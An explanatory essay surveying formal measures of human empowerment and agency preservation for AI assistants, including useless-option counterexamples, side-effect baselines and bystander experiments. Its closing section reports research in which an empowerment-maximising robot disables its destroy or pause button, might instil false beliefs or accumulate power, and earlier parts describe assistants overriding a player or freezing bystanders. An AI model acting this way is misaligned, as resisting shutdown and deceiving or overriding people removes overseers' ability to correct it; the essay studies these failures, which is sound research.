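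The submission's milder example is rearranging the sand in a desert. Thirty grains that can each lie in either of two spots have over a billion arrangements, or 30 bits. A helper rewarded for the count would gain far more by handing the prisoner a tray of sand than by unlocking the door. Rewarding the logarithm of the count instead doesn't help much, because each extra grain still adds a bit.

*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* defends a cautious version of the rule that bad options add nothing, in which an option adds no intrinsic value if every rational person must rank it below those already available. The paper also defends four other conditions, including that adding an option never makes a person's freedom of choice less valuable, but finds that the five conditions conflict.

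### Why a coarser description isn't enough

A modeller could respond by describing the world in less detail. If the state records only that there is sand in the tray, all the arrangements of the sand count as one state, and the tray adds nothing to the count.

Merging states works for near-duplicates, but not for options that are distinct and bad. Merging the million ways to suffer into one state still raises the key holder's count from four to five. The modeller can keep it at four only by leaving that state out, and the only reason to leave it out is that nobody wants it.

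A coarse description can also discard important differences, since some arrangements of the sand spell out a message that could bring help. The physical size of a difference doesn't show whether it matters either. A medicine and a poison may differ by a few atoms, while two worthless heaps of sand differ in the position of every grain. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent can perceive, which would remove differences too small to see but would still count the suffering, since a person would certainly perceive it. Whoever picks the level of detail is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, which differences matter to people.

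### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the objection formally. In their example, a person stands in a hall that leads to four rooms. Each room is a possible goal, and anyone who enters one stays there. There is also a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait.

A robot chooses between two interfaces. With the first, the switches work and the doors stay locked. With the second, the doors work and the switches are dead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate empowerment over the whole history of states, not just the last one:

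- *Working switches:* each step has eight distinguishable results, which are seven flips and no change. Three steps give 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits.
- *Working doors:* the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore locks the doors, even though the second interface would let the person attain any of the four goals with certainty.

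Counting only final states, as optionality does, leads to the same choice. After three steps the person can have changed none, one, two or three of the switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 settings, or 6 bits. With working doors they end up in the hall or in one of the rooms, so there are five final states, or 2.32 bits.

This example has no noise and nothing for the person to misunderstand, so none of the corrections for chance or ignorance would help. Adding goals wouldn't help either, because the board scores higher at every horizon once it has more switches than there are goals, and the gap grows without limit as switches are added. The proof doesn't show how often real interfaces look like this, but people usually control far more details than they care about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean and not about the position of each dust particle.

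### Averaging over what the person might want

The sprint submission proposes to measure how well a person could do at each of the things they might turn out to want. Let U be a utility function, and let p(U) be the probability that U is the one the person will settle on. The score is

Σ p(U) × (the average U the person would achieve if they tried to maximise U)

where the sum runs over all the utility functions. Ways to suffer add almost nothing, because a utility function that favours suffering has a probability close to zero. Results that the person can't aim for add nothing either, which takes care of the three stars and the scrambled cube. Falling just short of a target still earns partial credit if the nearby outcome is nearly as good.

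The proposal resembles Turner and colleagues' POWER, but it uses plausible goals instead of random rewards and a fallible person instead of an optimal agent. Foster describes a similar, earlier proposal from economics. In 1995, Kenneth Arrow suggested assigning probabilities to the utility functions a person might have and combining the values of the best available option under each.

This differs from averaging the utility functions first and then pursuing the average. Suppose the key holder will want either the garden or the kitchen tomorrow, with equal probability. The place they want will be worth 1 to them, the other 0, and the hall 0.6 either way. On average, the garden and the kitchen are worth 0.5 each and the hall 0.6, so a helper pursuing the average would keep the key holder in the hall permanently. A helper using the submission's measure would keep both the garden and the kitchen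 reachable and score 1, because by tomorrow the key holder will know which they want.

The submission illustrates the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. In this version, each box must go to a target of its own colour, but the colour of some boxes is hidden for the first two steps. When a small trained agent encountered one of these boxes, it waited for the colour to appear instead of pushing the box somewhere it couldn't be retrieved from.

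In a second puzzle, a person can't free a box without help. A helper with only five steps left can push it up into a big room, where the person could later move it to any of eight spots, or sideways into a corridor, where there are only two or three. A helper that maximises optionality pushes it into the big room. But the person wants the box on one of the targets, which are in the corridor, and can never get it there from the big room.

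The new measure avoids this mistake only if p(U) reflects what the person is likely to want. Suppose the corridor has two spots and the big room has eight, the person wants the box on one of the ten, and the helper thinks every spot is equally likely. Pushing the box into the big room then scores 0.8 and pushing it into the corridor scores 0.2, so the helper makes the same mistake as before. It pushes the box into the corridor only if it thinks the person is more likely than not to want a spot there. In Sokoban, the targets marked on the floor show where the boxes should go.

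### The logarithm of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of utility functions. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the garden. For each goal g, the robot works out the person's attainment capability, C:

- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if the run has ended without it.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average of C over the possible next states.

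Here γ is again the discount for delay, and the average depends on how the robot expects the person to act if g is what they want. *Individual power* combines the capabilities into a single score:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1.

The two researchers derive this formula from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). These are the main ones:

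- Relabelling the goals doesn't change the score, and neither does adding a goal that the person can't reach.
- If the person is equally able to attain some goal in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives them more power.
- Power increases if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.
- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change how situations rank.
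- The scores of two separate, independent situations add up.

The first two axioms, together with the requirement that the score rise smoothly with each capability, imply that the score depends on a sum with one term per goal. The axiom about moving capability gives reliably attainable goals more than proportional weight, the axiom about delay makes each term a power of C, and the last axiom introduces the logarithm.

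If a person can attain any of k goals immediately and with certainty, every capability C is 1 and the score is log₂ (k × 1^ζ) = log₂ k, whatever the value of ζ. Individual power is then the same as optionality, except that it counts goals instead of states. In the hall with four rooms, the score is 2 bits if the doors work. If the doors are locked, every capability is zero and the score is minus infinity, however many switches there are.

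The exponent matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one room has two buttons, each of which always leads to a different place. Another room also has two buttons, but each leads to one of two places with equal probability, so four places are possible. Each place is a goal, and there is no discount.

| Measure | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Optionality | 2 states (1 bit) | 4 states (2 bits) |
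| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Individual power if ζ were 1 | log₂ (2 × 1) = 1 bit | log₂ (4 × ½) = 1 bit |
| Individual power with ζ = 2 | log₂ (2 × 1) = 1 bit | log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits |

Of these measures, only individual power with an exponent above 1 ranks the certain outcomes higher, and Heitzig and Potham require ζ > 1 for this reason. They favour ζ = 2 for its symmetry. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose freely among eight rooms scores 3 bits, while someone whose lever sends them to one of the eight at random scores log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits, provided they start somewhere that meets none of the goals. The two scores are exact opposites only when ζ is 2.

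That is an argument from elegance, and the requirement that ζ exceed 1 is open to dispute. Modirshanechi and colleagues' measure can take the same form, and most of the people whose choices best fitted it had an exponent below 1. A helper built on Heitzig and Potham's axiom would sometimes overrule these people.

The formula also takes account of how well people choose. Suppose each option on a menu leads to a different goal, and the person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With ζ = 2, their scores are:

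| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Optionality | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 3.32 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham show that the best size for such a menu is (11 − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 10 here. Someone who chose more accurately would do best with a longer menu.

Options that nobody wants are now harmful. Adding 98 options that serve no goal to the menu of two lowers the person's chance of getting what they want from 92% to 10%, and their individual power from 0.75 to −5.6 bits. Ferreira and colleagues found similar reasoning in the hospital survey, where some people preferred smaller menus for others when a wrong choice could have very bad consequences.

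### What attainment guarantees about empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and the history of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. They prove that

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

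The proof goes through the chain one link at a time:

1. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so the history must contain information about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the largest possible error rate, e, into a minimum number of bits. For N equally likely goals, this *attainment floor* is log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The error rate is at most 1 − 2^I/N, so the floor rises with individual power.
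2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the history can't reveal more about the goal than those actions pass on.
3. The person's actual behaviour is one of the many ways of acting, and empowerment is the maximum over all of them.

The first link requires that no history satisfies two goals at once. These are the values, in bits, for the hall with four rooms:

| Interface | Attainment floor | Goal revelation | Information from actual behaviour | Empowerment |
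|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Switches work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Any quantity in the chain can be high while those to its left are low. The board of switches shows this for empowerment. For goal revelation, suppose a person asks to go to either the kitchen or the garden, and gets there nine times in ten but otherwise stays in the hall. The history then reveals 0.9 bits about their goal, and the attainment floor is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the two destinations and the person keeps asking in the same way, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because each destination still corresponds to one goal. But the attainment floor drops to zero, because the person never gets what they asked for. A real person would probably notice the swap and ask for the other destination, but that is harder with hundreds of scrambled controls than with two.

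A reported rise in empowerment is therefore no evidence that people can attain more of their goals. Very low empowerment is more informative, so a measure of this kind is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. If there are four equally likely goals and empowerment is zero, the attainment floor must also be zero, and people can't attain their goals more than a quarter of the time on average, which is no better than chance.

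To see how closely the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof implies. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the attainment floor 0.274.

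Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the attainment floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison of the 41.8% figure to a coin flip understates the agreement. On average, the state with the highest attainment floor had more goal revelation than 96% of the states in its environment.

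Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulation was also a favourable test, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and no controls were scrambled. It suggests that empowerment is a fair substitute for attainment when no options are worthless, but it can't show how the measures compare when many are.

The paper also gives a lower limit on goal revelation that an operator could estimate from a system's logs. Let p be the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and q the share in which they would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by accident. Then

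goal revelation ≥ p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.25, the limit is 0.96 bits. If p falls to zero, the limit is still 0.42 bits, because the outcomes of a system that reliably denies people what they want still carry information about what they wanted. An operator who knows p and q would do better to look at them directly.

### Who supplies the goals

Unlike the plain count, all of these repairs need a list of goals or a set of probabilities for them. The length and detail of the list can distort the result. Suppose the list has one goal for the kitchen and ten for the garden, one for each bench. A helper that can open only one of the two doors will open the garden's because more goals lie behind it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges this risk and the risk that someone manipulates the list. It suggests making every possible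 state a goal instead. For a person who can reliably reach whatever they aim for, the score is then close to the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so the tray of sand again counts as valuable.

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. Foster notes that Arrow's method can reduce to plain counting if every preference order is equally likely. The sprint submission recommends a wide distribution of utility functions, fairly close to uniform, as the safe choice for now, but the closer the distribution is to uniform, the more the measure behaves like the count it was meant to replace.

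People's present preferences could supply better probabilities, but preferences adapt to circumstances. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would like to be a doctor. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. A measure based on what Bob wants now wouldn't count the loss of his medical career. Some economists and philosophers would use the preferences Bob could *reasonably* have, but Costella points out that they can't agree on what is reasonable. She argues that people's actual preferences are enough if the measure also credits options they would reject, provided that having those options lets them express what they care about through their choices.

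A more modest fix is to exclude the options that nobody could reasonably want and count the rest. Ferreira and colleagues describe rules of this kind, under which a good apple and a good orange are both eligible but a rotten apple is not. Someone still has to judge which options are eligible, but they can do so without knowing any particular person's preferences. This would remove the ways to suffer and most arrangements of the sand. It wouldn't help with the box in Sokoban, where all the spots look equally reasonable until one knows where the targets are.

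An AI system could also tamper with the list. The author shares Mitelut and colleagues' worry that such a system could steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and suggests limiting how fast the probabilities may change, perhaps to a few bits a year. Another idea is for people to submit their utility functions as public computer programs, although they might lie about them to gain influence. The author calls these ideas highly speculative.

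Finally, the robot needs a model of how the person behaves. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses imperfectly, with fixed beliefs about what other people will do. The person also expects the worst from the robot unless the robot has committed itself. Heitzig and Potham chose that assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and say it isn't meant to be realistic.

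Errors in the robot's model can make it overestimate a person's power. Suppose the person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, but the model puts the figure at 101. With ζ = 2, the robot will offer a menu of 100 options and calculate that the person has 4.7 bits of power. Their actual score is zero, because they get what they want only one time in ten. An operator could catch the mistake by comparing predicted with actual success rates, but would have to find out what the person was trying to get.

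## Judging whether people's agency has been preserved

Judging whether an AI system has preserved people's agency requires a comparison rather than a single score. The result depends on four decisions: what to compare the present situation with, whose options to measure, whether to count options people no longer consider, and how to treat options they have used up.

### Compared with what?

Suppose the key holder could reach four places last year but can reach only three now, because a storm brought a tree down across the garden door. Their assistant didn't cause this, but a comparison with last year still shows a loss. Researchers who study *side effects*, the unintended changes an AI agent makes while doing its task, face the same problem. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) divide it into choosing a *baseline*, the state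 to compare with, and choosing a measure of how far the present state departs from that baseline. The agent earns its usual reward minus a penalty proportional to that measure. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, considers every state separately. R(x; y) describes how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there. Otherwise it is the average of γ^(number of steps) under the best policy for getting there, where γ is a discount for delay. If s is the present state and b the baseline, the measure is

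d = average over all states y of max[R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0]

Suppose the key holder is in the hall, one step from the room, the kitchen and the garden. With γ = 0.9, R is 1 for the hall and 0.9 for each of the other places. If a helper permanently bricks up the garden door, R for the garden falls to zero, and d is 0.9/4 = 0.225. If the kitchen had a back door to the garden, the key holder could still get there in two steps, so R for the garden would be 0.81 and d would be only 0.09/4 = 0.0225.

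A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner where it would be stuck forever. Neither push was strictly reversible, because pushing the box back left the agent on the wrong side of it. The agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner under the simpler penalty, but took the longer route and pushed it aside under relative reachability.

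The "max" in the formula keeps gains from cancelling losses. Suppose the helper bricks up the garden door but opens a new one to a cellar. The person can still reach four places, so their optionality hasn't changed, but relative reachability averaged over the five places is 0.18. Krakovna and colleagues object to penalising a fall in empowerment for the same reason, since an agent could destroy a dish of sushi and put a vase in its place without changing the score. Unchanged optionality therefore doesn't show that someone has kept any of their original options.

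The researchers tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it. In another, a belt carries a vase towards a drop that would break it, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt.

- *Starting state:* the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi away from the person, because eaten sushi counted as a loss no matter who ate it. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, so the penalty made its behaviour worse.
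- *Inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The agent left the sushi alone, but it rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Without the agent the vase would have broken, and saving it had made the states with a broken vase slower to reach. The agent didn't do this when the measure ignored delay and penalised only losses.
- *Stepwise inaction:* the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline avoided both problems. The comparison has to follow both worlds into the future, since otherwise putting a vase on the belt would cost nothing.

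The stepwise baseline is a good way to train an agent, but it can mislead an auditor judging the effect of years of use, who has to measure the cumulative change. If an assistant removed 1% of a person's remaining options every day, no single day would look alarming, but only 2.6% of the original options would be left after a year.

Dependence can also hide a loss of agency. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, someone who has used a navigation app for ten years may get lost without it. The app gives them more options than they would have if it were switched off today, but they may have fewer than if they had never had it, and the second comparison shows whether they have kept their ability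 to find their own way.

The experiments used a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For real people, the nearest substitute is usually a comparison group that doesn't use the system.

### Whose options?

Krakovna and colleagues calculate which states the AI agent itself can reach. As *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out, this does not measure what people can do. An auditor could apply the same formula to a person, but would still have to decide which people to include.

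Yang and colleagues study bystanders, who share a space with an assistant that serves somebody else. They calculate the bystander's effective empowerment at each moment and add up these scores over time, with a discount for delay, to get a total J. *Bystander disempowerment* is then

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The baseline is a *reference policy*, which in the experiments was an assistant acting at random in the same world with the same people.

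The worlds were five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They tested each kind with four sets of abilities, on 100 random layouts per set. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
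|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random.

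The middling rates are hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. Even if an assistant affected the bystander no more than the random one did, errors in the estimates alone could produce a loss in about half the layouts. The 96% rate is far above half. The 27% rate suggests that bystanders usually did no worse than with the random assistant, but that is an easy standard to meet, since a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. The program that generated the layouts started the user where boxes could trap them, so the rates don't apply to shared spaces in general.

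Some assistants harmed the bystander by getting in the way. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. A different assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the box did nothing for the user. An inaction baseline would show no loss here, since the bystander would have been trapped without the assistant too. Comparing it with the random assistant does show a loss, because the random assistant sometimes moves the box. So choosing a baseline also means deciding whether an assistant owes help to people it doesn't serve.

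Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also earned more reward, but users earned less. The method gives both people equal weight, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to justify, and it requires knowing what every bystander can do.

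They measure empowerment instead of reachability because a place can stay within someone's reach entirely through other people's actions. Suppose the person in the hall uses a wheelchair and steers it themselves. An assistant then takes over and steers to one of the four places at random every minute, whatever the person does. The person could still be in any of four places a minute from now, so the count stays at four. They will also get to every place eventually, so relative reachability without a discount shows no loss. With a discount of 0.9 per minute, it shows a loss of 0.16, because each of the other places now takes four minutes to reach on average instead of one. But the person's empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero.

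### Open doors or open minds?

An assistant can also change what people want while leaving them in full control of their movements. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems can shape the intentions they serve, and simulate this with a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. All four actions earn the same reward on average, and random outside influences raise or lower the value the person places on each. Over 10,000 choices, the person keeps choosing all four about equally often.

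The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever action it believes the person values most. Each recommendation affects the action's value only 1/200 as much as a random influence does, but the person ends up choosing one action almost exclusively. This is probably partly because random influences mostly cancel out, while influences in one direction add up. If each random influence is +1 or −1, 10,000 of them typically change a value by about 100. 10,000 recommendations worth 0.005 each add up to 50, always in favour of the action that is already ahead.

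The winning action need not be better than the others. In a separate simulation, the AI system only watches a person who picks at random among four actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the others give rewards of 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. All four give an average reward of 1, but the system's estimates shift with recent rewards, so it rates the third action best 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%.

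The person with the AI system also earned more reward than the person without it, so a measure of satisfaction would have shown an improvement. When the system had access only to the person's initial values, the narrowing was weaker but still occurred. A hard limit on how far the system could change the values largely prevented it, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial. The simulations assume that recommendations change what people value, so they show what could follow from a small effect but not how large the effect is in real people.

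All four actions remain available throughout, so the person's empowerment never changes. Salge and colleagues use a definition that takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, and persuasion changes only which of these the person follows.

Entropic choice, which Franzmeyer and colleagues base on the person's actual policy, does respond to persuasion. If someone who chose four actions equally often is persuaded to choose one 97% of the time and the others 1% each, entropic choice falls from 2 bits to 0.24. But it falls by the same amount if the person tries all four and freely settles into the same pattern.

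Goal revelation, a measure from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, can help tell these cases apart if someone recorded people's goals before the assistant arrived. Suppose many people start in the hall, and each of the four places is the original goal of a quarter of them. The table gives each measure in bits for a one-minute horizon.

| What happens | Empowerment | Entropic choice of each person | Goal revelation |
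|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wanders at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone goes where they originally wanted | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An assistant persuades everyone to go to the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| An assistant locks everyone in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment distinguishes the locked door from the other cases, and goal revelation distinguishes people who act on their own goals from people who all follow the same advice. But goal revelation would also fall to zero if the assistant had truthfully told everyone that the other three places were on fire. We need to examine what the assistant said, as well as where people went, to distinguish good advice from manipulation.

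### Kept or used?

A person with a voucher for any one of eight dishes can reach nine outcomes, including keeping the voucher. Once they order, only one outcome remains. A helper that maximises the number of outcomes they can reach therefore has a reason to stop them from ever ordering, even though a person who never picks an option gets no benefit from having many.

This has already happened in a small way. Du and colleagues tested their assistant in the game Lunar Lander. When they gave too much weight to empowerment, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

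Cannell, who argues for empowerment as the main goal of a safe AI, accepts that this goal favours saving and investing over spending, but thinks that most spending converts money into other things. An evening with friends turns it into social influence, and a submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. For exceptions such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, Cannell suggests that the AI discount the future as much as people do, or rely on learned human values in the short term. Cannell also thinks the game was too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing would give them more options than hovering.

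The reply about fuel works because landing leads to further options, so it doesn't help people who want to give options up, such as protesters who tie themselves to a tree or someone who gives away a fortune. The discount is also hard to set, because an AI that looks only a short way ahead hovers instead of landing, while one that looks very far ahead hoards. The same setting is unlikely to suit both planning a holiday and saving for a pension.

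Hoarding options is a smaller problem for an auditor than for a helper, because an auditor isn't trying to maximise anything. An auditor only needs to separate the options people gave up themselves from those someone else removed. Yang and colleagues' method partly does this by giving people the same policy with both assistants. If someone would spend their savings with either assistant, the spending itself doesn't count against the trained one. The method fails if the assistant persuaded them to spend, because a fixed policy can't represent persuasion.

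Counting attainable goals also removes part of the incentive to hoard. If the robot never lets the voucher's owner order, the owner's attainment capability is zero for all eight dishes under Heitzig and Potham's measure. The robot therefore has to obey eventually, although it may ask for confirmation first.

They work out how often a robot should ask for confirmation in a simple case. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and says the wrong one 10% of the time. If the person's answers disagree, the process starts again, and each answer adds a 1% discount for delay. Their formula gives a capability of 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it should ask once. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for people's mistakes.

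Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible order lets the person keep the power to choose for longer. A robot that cares about the person's later power may therefore still wait longer than they would like.

### Adding up people and years

Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds two people's scores, so a large gain for one can outweigh the other's loss of everything. Heitzig and Potham want to prevent this. If I is a person's individual power in bits, they combine people's scores as

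P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that controls aversion to inequality. Someone with no power contributes 1 to the sum, while someone with a great deal contributes almost nothing, so P depends mainly on the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people could have these scores:

| First person | Second person | Simple sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
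| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 | −0.001 |

The simple sum favours the last row, and P favours the first. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up the stronger of the two. Another is that some losses are so large that no gain by an equally powerful person can make up for them.

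The protection holds only against gains by a limited number of other people. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains by k others can make up for one person's loss of their only bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, k can be at most 1, so if two others each rose from 1 bit to more than 2, P would increase despite the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains by a million others requires a ξ of about 20. The researchers acknowledge that even their current level of inequality aversion may seem extreme.

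They then combine P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ of the average of [Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP)]^ρ

The sum runs over the present and all later moments t, γ is the robot's discount, and the average is over possible futures. The parameter η (eta) penalises uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. With η = 1, ρ = 1 and no discount, L is 1 if P is 2 in each of two years, but −0.09 if P is 4 in one year and 0 in the other, so a very good year doesn't make up for a year without power.

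A designer could use L as a test of preservation by requiring that it never fall below its starting value. Heitzig and Potham mention this requirement but warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. It would also bring back the sushi problem, because people's power can fall for reasons unrelated to the robot. Heitzig and Potham instead have the robot favour actions with higher L.

### A robot that won't be switched off

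Heitzig and Potham analyse what such a robot would do in several simplified situations, and many of the results are attractive. It would make binding commitments about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. It would usually divide resources equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with resources. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, though they don't analyse this formally.

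Other incentives are more worrying. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave everyone worse off, for instance when each person would cooperate only if they wrongly expected the others to cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

The robot would also try to stay switched on. In one model, a person has more power when the robot is active, and the robot can disable the buttons that pause and destroy it. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or would lose too much power without the robot. The robot therefore has more reason to prevent a pause when people depend on it more.

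Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem with a different method. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for *losses* of reachability disabled their off switch. Agents penalized for any change in reachability left the switch alone, but such a penalty can also discourage an agent from making improvements.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that the refusal is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as L measures it. But the robot calculates L from its own model of the world and of people's behaviour. People have most reason to stop a robot when its model is wrong, and then its estimate of what they would lose may be wrong too.

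One change they suggest, which might help, is to make the robot plan as though there were always a small chance that it would start acting at random or working to reduce people's power. They propose this to make people less dependent on the robot and to protect them if it fails. It would probably also give the robot a reason to leave the off switch working, because people would need the switch if the robot turned against them. The strength of that reason would depend on the chance of failure the designers chose.
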